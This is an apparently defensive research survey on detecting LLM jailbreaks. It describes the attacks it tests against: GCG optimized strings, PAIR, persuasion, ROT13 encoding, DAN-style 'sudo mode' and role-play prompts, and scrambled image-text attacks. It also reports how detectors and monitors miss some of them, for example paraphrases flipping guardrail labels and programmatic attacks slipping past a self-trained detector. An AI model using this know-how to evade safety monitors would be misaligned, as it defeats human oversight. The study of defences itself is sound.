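Ransomware with renumbered functions still encrypts files, but a reworded jailbreak may get a refusal. People are sensitive to wording too. *Hiding in Plain Text* cites the classic example of "90% survival" and "10% mortality", which state the same fact but affect readers differently. It models a jailbreak in a similar way, by separating a prompt's goal from its framing. The goal gives the request a value on several considerations, and the framing decides how much weight each one gets:

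preference = the sum of (weight from the framing × value from the goal) over all considerations

The model complies if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a request has a value of 3 for helpfulness and −4 for harm, and the threshold is 0. With both weights set to 1, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If a fictional setting halves the weight on harm, the total becomes 3 − 2 = 1 and the model complies, although the goal hasn't changed. This is a theoretical picture of refusal, which the researchers didn't measure inside a network.

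Suppose a jailbreak x works, its paraphrase x′ does not, and both have the same representation, f(x) = f(x′). A detector that receives only this representation must classify both prompts the same way. That may be acceptable, since a defender may also want to flag failed attempts. More is lost when an attack depends on exact wording. A machine-optimized string has no meaning to preserve, so a paraphrase would probably drop it and keep only the harmful request. A fully invariant representation would then be identical for the attack and the bare request, erasing the evidence of the attack's family. For persuasive attacks, invariance would help group different versions of the same argument, since persuasion usually survives rewording.

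Some evidence for this contrast comes from tests of SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly changes a prompt and checks whether the model's responses stay consistent. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on GCG, which appends an optimized string to the prompt, and PAP, which uses persuasion. The table shows SmoothLLM's AUROC for separating each attack from benign prompts.

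| Target model | GCG (exact wording) | PAP (persuasion) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.551 | 0.634 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.970 | 0.733 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.659 | 0.310 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.864 | 0.490 |

On three of the four models, random edits exposed the exact-wording attack much better than the persuasive one. This is only moderate support because Llama 2 is an exception and random edits are not paraphrases.

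Text has a few exact, reversible operations, but they do not solve the problem of defining paraphrase invariance. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, and applying it twice restores the original. Together with doing nothing, it forms a group, so it meets the formal definition as well as renumbering does. But ROT13 is also one of the 35 attack methods that Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* Attackers use it hoping that the model can decode the request but has not been trained to refuse it in that form. A representation that ignored ROT13 might reveal the underlying request, but it would discard the encoding that makes the prompt a jailbreak.

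Disassembly errors and packing keep malware detectors from being exactly invariant in practice, which considerably narrows the gap between code and text. But a function that a disassembler misses is still in the program, and a better tool could find it. Even a perfect tool for rewording text would not settle which rewordings a detector should ignore. Repacked malware also normally keeps working, whereas a reworded jailbreak prompt may stop working.

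### Sentence meaning

The most obvious substitute for code equivalence is sentence meaning, which ignores wording. Pinneri and Louizos first measured how far six open guardrails were from judging by meaning alone. Among responses that a guardrail had confidently scored as unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it labeled safe. Fewer than 1% of the confidently safe responses had a paraphrase that it labeled unsafe. The unsafe group seems to have been small, judging by round percentages such as 50, 60 and 75, but the difference between the two groups is very large.

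Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guardrail to give all paraphrases of a response the same target score, with no new human labels. If five paraphrases get safety scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90, their mean is about 0.37, and training toward it would make the three lowest-scoring versions look safer. Their method instead checks whether the scores are skewed. Here the two high scores skew the distribution upward, so the method uses the 25th percentile, 0.12, as the target.

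This training reduced label flips by about 58% on average and slightly improved accuracy on a separate safety benchmark. Training toward the mean often reduced flips even more, but accuracy fell because the guardrails drifted toward labeling everything safe. A guardrail that labels everything safe is trivially invariant because its output never changes, as is a function that maps every program to 0.

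Flips still occurred when Pinneri and Louizos reworded responses in styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard model, flips among confidently unsafe responses fell from 58% to 37%, but flips among confidently safe ones rose from 6% to 10%. For the larger Granite Guardian model, flips among confidently safe responses rose from 19% to 27%.

Sentence meaning includes the payload, which is a more basic drawback for recognizing jailbreak families. A role-play and a fake emergency that both ask for a phishing email may be closer in meaning than two uses of the same role-play, one for phishing and one for picking locks. The experiments also scored responses rather than prompts, so they did not test whether consistent scores help to group exploits.

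### Framing without the goal

*Hiding in Plain Text* tries to remove the payload by learning separate representations of goal and framing. This requires prompts that share one but not the other. The researchers started from benign requests and from jailbreaks produced by PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another. GPT-4.1 then changed either the goal or the framing while keeping the other. The resulting collection, GoalFrameBench, also includes the bare requests and has 6,269 prompts, which form about 87,000 pairs with a shared goal and 89,000 with a shared framing.

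ReDAct is a small network trained on these pairs. It takes the activations of an unchanged language model (the numbers it computes at each layer) and produces one vector for the goal and one for the framing. For framing, the main part of the loss is

loss = −log[exp(s⁺/0.1) / (exp(s⁺/0.1) + the sum of exp(s⁻/0.1))]

where s⁺ is the similarity between two prompts with the same framing, and each s⁻ is the similarity to a prompt with a different one. If s⁺ is 0.8 and two other prompts have similarities of 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.05. If the first of those rises to 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69, so training pushes that prompt away. Other terms discourage overlap between the goal and framing vectors and require the two together to reconstruct the original activations.

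The separation was only partial. On Llama 3 8B, framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and the goal explained 18%. On Mistral 7B, these figures are 23% and 19% in the main results but 25% and 26% in the appendix, so it is unclear whether that vector reflected framing more than goal.

FrameShield, the detector built on ReDAct, finds the directions that account for 80% of the variation in the framing vectors of about 1,200 benign prompts. It scores a new prompt by how far the prompt's vector extends in the remaining directions. One version uses the language model's last layer. The other uses the layer that best separates 125 benign prompts from 125 harmful ones, so that version needs some harmful examples.

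Across eight language models, FrameShield's average accuracy on GoalFrameBench was about 73% for the last-layer version and 81% for the selected-layer version. JBShield, an earlier activation-based detector, averaged 67%. When the researchers tested FrameShield on categories of goal they had left out of the benign reference set, the two versions averaged 72% and 74%. On one model, Qwen2.5 7B, the selected-layer version fell from 94% to 65%. A detector that ignored the goal should not lose so much accuracy when the goal is new.

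These tests also did not withhold any framings, although an unseen framing is closest to what this report calls an unseen family. Good performance on new goals shows that a detector may recognize a familiar framing when the goal changes, but not how it would classify an unseen framing.

Harmless requests with a suspicious framing are a difficult case for this approach. GoalFrameBench contains a request for ways to cheat in online exams and a request for advice on preventing piracy, both presented as research for a film script. If the framing vector contained nothing about the goal, FrameShield would have to flag both or neither. *Hiding in Plain Text* therefore deliberately leaves some information about the goal in the framing vector. It also argues that the two can't be completely separated because many goals and framings don't make sense together. The remaining goal information may help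 detect attacks, but it could also make a familiar role-play look new because of its payload.

### The target model's activations

Another possibility is to compare prompts by the target model's activations, without first separating goal from framing. Two prompts would then be similar if the model processes them similarly, even if they share few words. But activations also reflect wording, and a classifier can learn to rely on wording instead of meaning.

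Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* with probes, simple classifiers trained on activations. The probes separated malicious from benign prompts with more than 98% accuracy when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training data. On two other collections of malicious prompts, they caught at most 43%. Counting words and short phrases worked almost as well on the original collections, which suggests that the probes may have needed little more than surface patterns.

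The researchers then replaced harmful content with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe for Gemma 3 4B correctly classified only 24% of one set of these harmless prompts, but 83% after GPT-4o reworded them. The experiment used plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, and the activations may contain information about meaning that the probes did not use. But the result is strong evidence that a classifier does not become invariant to paraphrase just because it uses a language model's activations as input.

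In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) compress activations much further. At each layer, they stack the activations from many prompts into a three-dimensional array, with one dimension for prompts, one for word positions and one for the model's internal features. They approximate this array as a sum of 20 simple patterns, discard the rest, and describe each prompt by how strongly it shows each pattern. A classifier trained on labeled prompts then separated jailbreaks from benign prompts consistently well across eight language models, often from the early layers onward.

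They also used the classifier to choose which layers to skip in a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. Skipping any layer where the classifier's estimated probability of a jailbreak was above 0.7 stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the responses to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact. Skipping only the attention components, which move information between word positions, stopped 61 jailbreaks.

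The 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because garbled or cut-off responses counted as successful defenses. The test jailbreaks also came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks, and Kadali and Papalexakis did not withhold any technique from training. Most of the 22 failures were persona and role-play prompts, which repeat their instructions throughout the text. Kadali and Papalexakis point out that an attack can escape if it affects many layers weakly and none strongly. They did not test GCG or PAIR, so it is unclear whether the 20 patterns would capture an optimized string or a fluent reframing.

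### The path through the layers

Zhang and colleagues track how a prompt's position changes from layer to layer. Their method, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), assumes that a jailbreak starts close to harmful requests and later moves toward benign ones, which is why the model answers it. Benign prompts should stay near other benign prompts throughout.

MTK compares each new prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts, none of which are jailbreaks. At each layer, it sorts the reference prompts by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. In a simplified version that uses only the nearest benign prompt, a list that begins malicious, malicious, benign gives a rank of 3. A benign prompt might then have ranks of 1, 1, 2 and 1 over four layers, while a jailbreak might have 3, 5, 2 and 1. An outlier detector trained only on the ranks of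 benign prompts flags unusual sequences.

Doubling every activation at a layer, or rotating all the points together, would not change the order of the distances, so their ranks would stay the same. MTK is therefore exactly invariant to a well-defined group of transformations, as a representation of a call graph can be. But these transformations act on the model's internal coordinates, and rewording a prompt is not one of them, so whether two paraphrases follow similar paths has to be tested empirically.

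MTK's AUROC, averaged over ten attack methods, was between 0.92 and 0.95 on each of four language models. It did well on GCG, PAP and translation into Zulu, even though these work very differently. All ten methods were new to MTK because it trains on no jailbreaks. Some of the malicious reference prompts came from the same collection as the requests used in the test attacks, but this probably made little difference, since reference prompts from another source gave similar results.

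MTK also flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, at a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary benign prompts. This is encouraging given how strongly Wang and colleagues' probes reacted to such words, but a quarter of MTK's benign reference prompts were of this kind.

MTK's detection rate for GCG attacks fell from 93% at a false positive rate of 5% to 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. Its lowest AUROC in the comparison across the four language models was 0.835, for one attack on Vicuna 7B. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MTK would fail on a jailbreak that stayed close to benign prompts at every layer.

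MTK is the best of these substitutes for detecting unfamiliar attacks, but it was not designed to tell families apart. If most jailbreaks move from malicious to benign neighbors, that shared path helps detect them but may be useless for sorting them into families. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether prompts that use the same exploit follow more similar paths than prompts that use different exploits.

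### Do attack methods share internal features?

Kirch and colleagues investigated what different attack methods have in common. They wrote 300 harmful requests in 36 forms, one plain and 35 that each used a different method, which gave 10,800 prompts. They ran these on five open-weight models and trained probes to predict from a prompt's activations whether the prompt would succeed. In one experiment, they trained the probes on all the methods and tested them on new prompts from the same methods. In another, they withheld one of the most successful methods at a time and tested the probes on that method. The table gives the range of accuracy across three types of probe, and in the last column accuracy is averaged over the withheld methods.

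| Target model | Accuracy on known methods | Accuracy on withheld methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70–77% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86–88% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81–83% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 87–89% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79–81% | 41–51% |

Accuracy fell on every model, and Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features. Ministral, which had no specific safety training, is a partial exception.

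The probes had detected a real feature of the known methods. When the researchers shifted a model's activations in the direction that one type of probe associated with jailbreak success, average compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41%. Shifting them in the opposite direction reduced it to about 5%.

The low accuracy on withheld methods is harder to interpret. The training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, but the researchers appear to have tested each withheld method at its natural success rate. The best method against Gemma succeeded about 35% of the time, so a probe would be about 35% accurate on it by always predicting success and about 65% accurate by always predicting failure. Some of the drop could come from a badly placed threshold rather than from different features. AUROC would have helped separate the two explanations. Kirch and colleagues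 also acknowledge that there might be shared features their probes could not find.

Other research suggests that jailbreaks do have something in common. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) reports that different jailbreaks consistently move activations out of the region occupied by plain harmful requests, starting in the early layers. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) proposes a more direct test: extract a vector from one type of jailbreak and see whether steering the model with it makes other types fail. Kirch and colleagues list this study among those that suggest shared features.

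These findings can be compatible. Most jailbreaks might move a prompt's activations out of the region of plain harmful requests, while what determines whether a particular prompt succeeds differs between methods. Open-set recognition could then use the shared movement to identify a prompt as a jailbreak and the differences to identify its family. But the probe results do not show that a new method lands far from the known ones, because a probe can also fail when the new method's activations overlap with those of a known method that succeeds on different requests.

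## How well do detectors catch jailbreak types withheld from training?

Published tests on withheld jailbreaks measure whether a detector labels an unseen attack as an attack, not whether it recognizes the attack as new. These goals can conflict. An unseen type that closely resembles known ones is easy to catch, but an open-set classifier would probably mistake it for one of them.

Even by this weaker standard, results range from catching every withheld attack to catching none, partly because the detectors train on different data. *Alert* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a test "full-shot" if every attack template in it also appears in the training data, and "few-shot" if only some do. A "zero-shot" detector trains on harmless prompts and plainly worded harmful ones, but no jailbreaks.

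### Withholding one type at a time

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues ran the most direct few-shot test. They gathered 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts, nearly all from the JailbreakHub collection, and fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to tell them apart. When the training data included every type, BERT missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. The researchers then withheld the five types that had enough examples, one at a time.

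| Withheld type | What the prompt does | AUROC | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | Asks the model to play a part | 0.99 | 4% |
| Superior model | Tells the model to act as a more powerful model | 1.00 | 0% |
| Sudo mode | Claims to switch on unrestricted access | 1.00 | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Asks the model to act as if already jailbroken | 0.99 | 4% |
| Ethical appeal | Gives a moral reason for breaking the rules | 0.99 | 8% |

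BERT achieved this while flagging few of the other prompts. The test kept the original ratio of about nine other prompts to each jailbreak, so the 99% accuracy reported for ethical appeals implies a false positive rate below 1%.

Hawkins and colleagues attribute the differences to similarity between types. Superior model, sudo mode and simulated jailbreaking are all forms of privilege escalation, so withholding one of them leaves two similar types in the training data. Ethical appeal has no similar types, and BERT missed it most often. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because BERT missed simulated jailbreaking as often as role-play. Role-play was also at a disadvantage because it is the most common type, so withholding it left the least data to train on.

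Some examples of each withheld type were probably mislabeled as other types and so stayed in the training data. The researchers labeled only some of the jailbreaks by hand, including just ten ethical appeals, and trained classifiers to label the rest. Those classifiers were a little over 80% accurate.

The jailbreaks also share vocabulary across types, with words such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now") among their most common keywords. On known types, a model that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.987, not far below BERT's 0.997. Removing role-play from the training data does not remove these words, so BERT may have recognized the way people wrote jailbreaks at the time rather than anything about how they work. The researchers also excluded non-English jailbreaks and those made of random-looking characters. Their result is good evidence that a small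 detector can generalize between related handwritten jailbreaks, but an attack from a different source could be much harder to detect.

### Ten months of new jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues tested detectors on prompts in date order. Their collection, JailbreaksOverTime, has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. The researchers found 54 jailbreaks hidden in WildChat and relabeled them.

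About 900 of the jailbreaks are texts people posted on forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 are simulated traffic based on the 76 exploits from JailbreakChat. For each day, the researchers drew ten exploits at random. About half the time, they imitated a novice, who is more likely to choose an exploit with many votes on the site. Otherwise they imitated an experienced user, who prefers exploits that are gaining votes quickly. An exploit entered the stream only on the day its votes peaked. Nearly every jailbreak received its own harmful request, so a detector could not succeed by memorizing requests.

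When trained on the first month alone, the main detector, a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, had its miss rate rise from 0.2% to 5.5%. This rise understates how often the detector misses new exploits, because the later months also contain old ones. If half of the last month's jailbreaks used exploits from the first month, and the detector still missed only 0.2% of those, it would have to miss 10.8% of the others to reach 5.5% overall. The researchers did not report miss rates for old and new exploits separately.

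The researchers then tried self-training. Each week, the current detector labeled all the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct and trained the next detector on everything collected so far. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. A detector retrained on correct human labels for every prompt also missed 0.3%.

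Self-training depends on the detector labeling most new prompts correctly. Suppose 100 jailbreaks with a new exploit arrive in one week. If the detector catches 95, the next version trains on 95 correct labels and five wrong ones, and will probably learn to recognize the exploit. If it catches only ten, the other 90 enter the training data as harmless prompts, and retraining teaches the detector to ignore the exploit.

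The results with less initial training data fit this explanation. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%. The last two rows show results with weekly retraining.

| Method | Trained on one week at first | Trained on one month at first |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Retraining on the detector's own labels | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Retraining on human labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |

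With one week of initial data and monthly retraining, self-training missed 4.4%, hardly better than no retraining. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-training from one week of data was slightly worse than no retraining, missing 2.5% instead of 2.0%. Retraining only the detector's final layer on labels the detector produced itself also made it worse, even with a month of initial data. Most of these comparisons come from single runs, so the small differences may be noise.

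Self-training therefore handled this stream very well, but the stream changed slowly. It contained only single prompts with reusable exploits that people wrote by hand in 2023. Piet and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know about the detector or does not try to evade it.

### Active Monitoring: testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues expected self-training to fail on a radically new kind of attack, so they built a second system that ignores how a prompt looks. Active Monitoring is built around the payload test described earlier, which checks whether a suspected exploit also unlocks other harmful requests. It has four steps:

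1. A language model answers the prompt, and OpenAI's moderation tool checks the response. If the response is harmless, the process stops.
2. GPT-4o-mini separates the exploit from the payload, correctly about 95% of the time.
3. The system combines the exploit with each of the ten test requests, and a small model (Mistral 7B) answers. The researchers chose requests that Mistral refuses when they appear without an exploit.
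4. The moderation tool counts the kinds of harm in the ten responses, and five or more make the prompt a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm rather than harmful responses keeps the system from mistaking a long, single-purpose prompt for a reusable exploit. Given such a prompt, Mistral may ignore the inserted request and keep answering the original one. All ten responses could then be harmful, but they would contain only one kind of harm.

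At a false positive rate of 1%, Active Monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that got a harmful response. (The paper's introduction once gives 4.1% as the true positive rate, which is a misprint.) It missed 18.5% of all jailbreaks, including failed attempts, mainly because its first step discards any prompt that gets a harmless response. The self-trained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks at the same false positive rate, so it was much better on the kinds of attack it had trained on.

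The systems' ranking reversed on attacks from outside the collection. The researchers used two programs that generate jailbreaks automatically. They generated 24 strings with GCG, which optimizes a string of characters, and 32 texts with AutoDAN, which evolves readable text. They combined each with 50 harmful requests, which gave 2,800 prompts. The table shows the share of these prompts that each system caught.

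| Attack | Counted over | Self-trained detector | Active Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | All attacks | 9% | 40% |
| AutoDAN | Attacks with a harmful response | 10% | 51% |
| GCG | All attacks | 12% | 59% |
| GCG | Attacks with a harmful response | 14% | 79% |

The self-trained detector missed about nine in ten of these attacks, even though it had become nearly perfect on the stream. If many of them had arrived during the ten months, it would have labeled most of them harmless and trained on those labels. This is the clearest evidence that good performance on new handwritten jailbreaks may not carry over to a different kind of attack.

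Active Monitoring did far better but still missed about half of the effective AutoDAN attacks. Piet and colleagues attribute these misses to the second step, where GPT-4o-mini has trouble finding the exploit when part of the prompt is nonsense. The method therefore still depends partly on a prompt's appearance. It also depends on Mistral, since an exploit that works only on the deployed model would fail the ten trials.

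The two systems also complement each other on the original stream. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful response, and Active Monitoring caught three quarters of those. A prompt that only Active Monitoring flags is a good candidate for an analyst to examine because it might be a new type of jailbreak. It might also be a false alarm or a familiar type that the trained detector missed. Active Monitoring alone cannot distinguish new exploits from old ones, because it flags both when they work.

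### Alert: training on harmful requests instead of jailbreaks

Zero-shot detectors avoid overfitting to known jailbreaks because they train on none. Lin and colleagues trained theirs, also called Alert, to separate harmless prompts from undisguised harmful requests, then tested whether it labels jailbreaks as harmful. This approach can work only if the target model's activations still reveal the harmful request after an attacker has disguised it.

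Alert reads activations from the model's fourth layer because the differences between harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts were largest around there. Inside that layer, the model computes two lists of numbers from the same input and multiplies them entry by entry. One list acts as a gate, so a small entry in it can almost erase a strong signal of harm in the other. For example, an entry of 5 with a gate of 0.02 becomes 0.1. Alert therefore uses both lists before they are multiplied.

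To check whether this helps, Lin and colleagues calculated a relative difference for each entry:

relative difference = |average for the group − average for harmful prompts| / standard deviation for harmful prompts

Suppose an entry averages 2 for harmful prompts (with a standard deviation of 0.5), 1 for harmless prompts and 1.8 for jailbreaks. The relative difference from harmful prompts is then 2 for harmless prompts and 0.4 for jailbreaks. A classifier that learns to separate harmful from harmless prompts by this entry will label most jailbreaks harmful, even though it has never trained on one.

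The researchers picked the 200 entries where this pattern was strongest. In both lists, the relative difference for jailbreaks never exceeded 1, while for harmless prompts it often did. This selection would exaggerate the pattern in any data. But when the researchers selected entries from the layer's ordinary output in the same way, neither group's relative difference exceeded 1 in any entry, so the comparison still favors reading the two lists separately.

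Lin and colleagues tested Alert with three attacks on three language models, using three collections of harmful requests. They report that it was always among the best two detectors, and that its average accuracy and F1 were at least 10% better than those of the next best zero-shot detector. However, they chose which layer to use by looking at AutoDAN attacks, so jailbreaks influenced the design even though none were in the training data.

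Alert is also further from recognizing families. It is trained with the same label for jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, so a flag does not show whether the prompt contains an exploit.

### LoD: near-perfect AUROC and many misses

In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They call their method Learning to Detect, or LoD. In the first of two stages, they trained a simple classifier for each layer of the model to estimate the probability that an input is unsafe, using 100 harmless inputs and 100 plainly harmful ones. They kept the layers where this classifier was at least 90% accurate, so each input becomes a short list of probabilities, one per remaining layer.

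In the second stage, an autoencoder learns to reconstruct these lists for 320 harmless inputs. An unusual list should be harder to reconstruct, so the outlier score is the squared reconstruction error. For example, suppose an attack's probabilities over four layers are (0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder returns (0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), which is closer to the harmless lists it learned from. The score is 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.58.

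LoD can catch attacks it has never trained on because jailbreaks, which aim to make the model's final output comply, tend to leave traces in the middle of the network. In the tests, average probabilities for attacks were lower than for plain harmful inputs but still clearly higher than for harmless ones.

In the first version of the paper, LoD's average AUROC over five unseen attacks was 0.9999 on each of three models. In a revised version, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, it was between 0.971 and 0.984 over six attacks. For the main results, the harmless test inputs came from SEED-Bench in the first version and from MM-Vet2 in the revised one. MM-Vet2 includes more demanding tasks, such as writing code to reproduce a figure. The training data came from the same sources and all five original attacks appear in both versions, so the change in harmless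 inputs is the most likely reason for the drop.

An average AUROC above 0.97 is still high. The next table, also from the revised version, shows the share of attacks that LoD caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Unseen attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack (presents the request as a flowchart) | 47.7% | 99.9% | 70.5% |
| JOOD (transforms the input so that it looks unfamiliar) | 44.3% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
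| HADES (uses a specially constructed image) | 98.0% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| MML (scrambles the request across image and text) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VAJM (adds optimized noise to the image) | 79.7% | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| UMK (optimizes both the image and a text prefix) | 22.3% | 79.0% | 89.5% |
| Average | 48.7% | 76.4% | 71.7% |

LoD caught none of the MML attacks on LLaVA, although its AUROC for them was 0.965. This can happen when a few harmless inputs score higher than every attack. If 14 of 400 harmless inputs did so and the other 386 scored lower than every attack, the AUROC would be 386/400 = 0.965, but a threshold that flagged only four harmless inputs would miss all the attacks. With a looser threshold, meant to flag about 10% of harmless inputs, LoD's F1 on MML was between 0.91 and 0.96, so it caught most of them.

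MML gives the model an image of mirrored text and a scrambled list of the same words, then asks it to work out the title and write matching content. Liang and colleagues suggest that the attack scores fairly low because this hides its harmful meaning. They also found that one harmless request to write code for a figure scored higher than an MML attack.

In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language detector on harmless examples and distorted copies of them. They made the copies by pairing an image with the wrong question, inserting a harmful concept, or wrapping the question in a suspicious template. The detector's AUROC was about 0.98 on each of three collections of attacks, though it also flagged a fifth of harmless inputs that were long, complex or unusually formatted. Training on only one kind of distortion lowered its AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.92. Much of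 its success therefore depends on how well the researchers guessed what future attacks will have in common.

### What accounts for the spread

Much of the difference between the few-shot results comes from how closely the unseen attacks resembled the training data. BERT missed at most 8% of any withheld type when the other types came from the same online communities, but Piet and colleagues' detector missed about 90% of attacks written by a program. Kirch and colleagues' probes, which predict whether a jailbreak will succeed, were also less accurate on withheld methods.

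Detectors that train on no attacks depend more on whether an attack leaves the kind of trace they measure. Perplexity filters, for example, flag text that a language model predicts poorly, so they catch the strings that GCG appends but not a fluent role-play. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out this limitation and concludes more generally that guardrails lack "universality", because many do not adapt well to other attack types or other language models.

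In the LoD tests, GradSafe, a detector that uses the model's gradients (how its parameters would change in training), caught every MML attack on CogVLM at a false positive rate of 1%, while LoD caught none. On the other five attacks, GradSafe caught at most 5% and LoD at least 70%. The choice of attacks therefore heavily affects each detector's average and can reverse which one ranks higher.

Adjusting a detector can also make it better at catching one attack and worse at catching another. When Liang and colleagues added plainly harmful inputs to the autoencoder's training, the AUROC for MML rose on all three models (from 0.880 to 0.991 on CogVLM, for example), but the AUROC for JOOD fell on all three (from 0.989 to 0.900 on Qwen2.5-VL, for example). Developers who tune a detector on the attacks they have may not notice that it has become worse at catching unseen attacks.

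Results also depend on the harmless prompts a study uses, even when the study is only about attacks. LoD went from almost no errors to many missed attacks at a strict threshold, probably because the harmless test inputs became harder. *Beyond AUROC* argues that the behavior of detectors that read a model's activations may depend on the reference and calibration data used to compute scores and set thresholds, as well as on the prompt. Two studies can therefore report different results for the same detector and attack.

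Researchers also measure attack success in different ways. Wang, Ji and colleagues distinguish the share of attacks that get past the guardrail from the share that get past it and draw a harmful response from the model. If a guardrail blocks 60 of 100 attacks, and the model refuses 30 of the remaining 40 and responds harmfully to the other 10, the first figure is 40% and the second is 10%. The second figure measures the harm that gets through, but using it to judge the guardrail credits the guardrail with the model's own refusals.

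These measurement choices can change a result a great deal, but they can't explain the largest gap among the few-shot tests. Counting only the GCG attacks that drew a harmful response raised the self-trained detector's catch rate from 12% to just 14%. Training on ten months of jailbreaks had barely helped the detector catch optimized strings.

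## Can a monitor tell that attacks come from outside the known families?

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, by Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), describes a monitor meant to report when attacks are new, which none of the detectors in the previous section does. It reads a stream of attack prompts and raises an alarm when the recent ones fit no known source. A source here is an attack method applied to a particular target model, such as GCG against Llama 2, so attacks are grouped by the method that generated them rather than by technique.

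### Why a switch between known sources must not raise an alarm

The monitor runs a statistical test. Its null hypothesis, the assumption it keeps until the evidence against it is strong enough, is that some known source produced the current prompts. Let P₁, …, P_K be the distributions of the target model's activations under the K known sources, and let Q be the distribution behind the current prompts. Then the null hypothesis is

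H₀: Q is one of P₁, …, P_K

An attacker who switches from GCG to a known role-play attack changes Q, but H₀ is still true. The developer already has both attacks in the red-team data, so an alarm would only waste an analyst's time.

Ordinary change detectors would raise that alarm because they look for any departure from a single starting distribution. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) provides a general framework for such detectors that limits false alarms without assuming independent data. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) handles a set of possible starting distributions by using the one with the least evidence against it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge borrowing this method, but they let the stream move from one distribution in the set to another without counting the move as a change to detect.

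The monitor must therefore reject every known source before it raises an alarm. Many procedures for running several tests at once, such as the Bonferroni correction, reject the overall hypothesis as soon as one test gives a strong enough result. Here, that would cause a false alarm on a stream of GCG prompts, because they are strong evidence against every known source except GCG.

### How Persist-3 works

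The main detector, Persist-3, takes the target model's activations for each prompt before the model responds. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the known attacks vary most, to compress the activations into a vector z of at most 32 numbers.

For each known source k, the detector then measures how far z lies from that source's average μₖ, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

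Sₖ = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The matrix Σₖ describes how the source's prompts spread out, so the distance gives less weight to directions where they vary a lot. If a source has a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated, a prompt 3 units away scores 1 in the first direction and 9 in the second.

Next, the detector converts each distance to a conformal p-value pₖ by comparing it with the distances of n calibration prompts from source k, as Transcend does for malware. The evidence against source k is −log pₖ, so a p-value of 0.5 gives evidence of 0.69 and a p-value of 0.01 gives 4.61. The detector adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator of pₖ, which keeps pₖ from falling below 1/(n + 1) and so keeps the evidence finite.

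Persist-3 averages this evidence for each source over the last ten prompts and takes the smallest average. It raises an alarm when that minimum stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row. Qian and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that kept alarms within set limits on streams from known sources, without using any data from the withheld source. The threshold for short streams was 2.386. If a source's p-values on its own prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average evidence against that source is about 1, so the threshold leaves some room for chance variation.

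### An example with two sources

Suppose A and B are known and C is not. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every prompt from the same source get the same p-values:

- A prompt from A has a p-value of 0.5 for A and 0.01 for B.
- A prompt from B has a p-value of 0.01 for A and 0.5 for B.
- A prompt from C has a p-value of 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B.

The table shows the average evidence for different mixtures of ten prompts.

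| Last ten prompts | Evidence against A | Evidence against B | Minimum | At or above 2.386? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from A | 0.69 | 4.61 | 0.69 | No |
| 6 from A, 4 from B | 2.26 | 3.04 | 2.26 | No |
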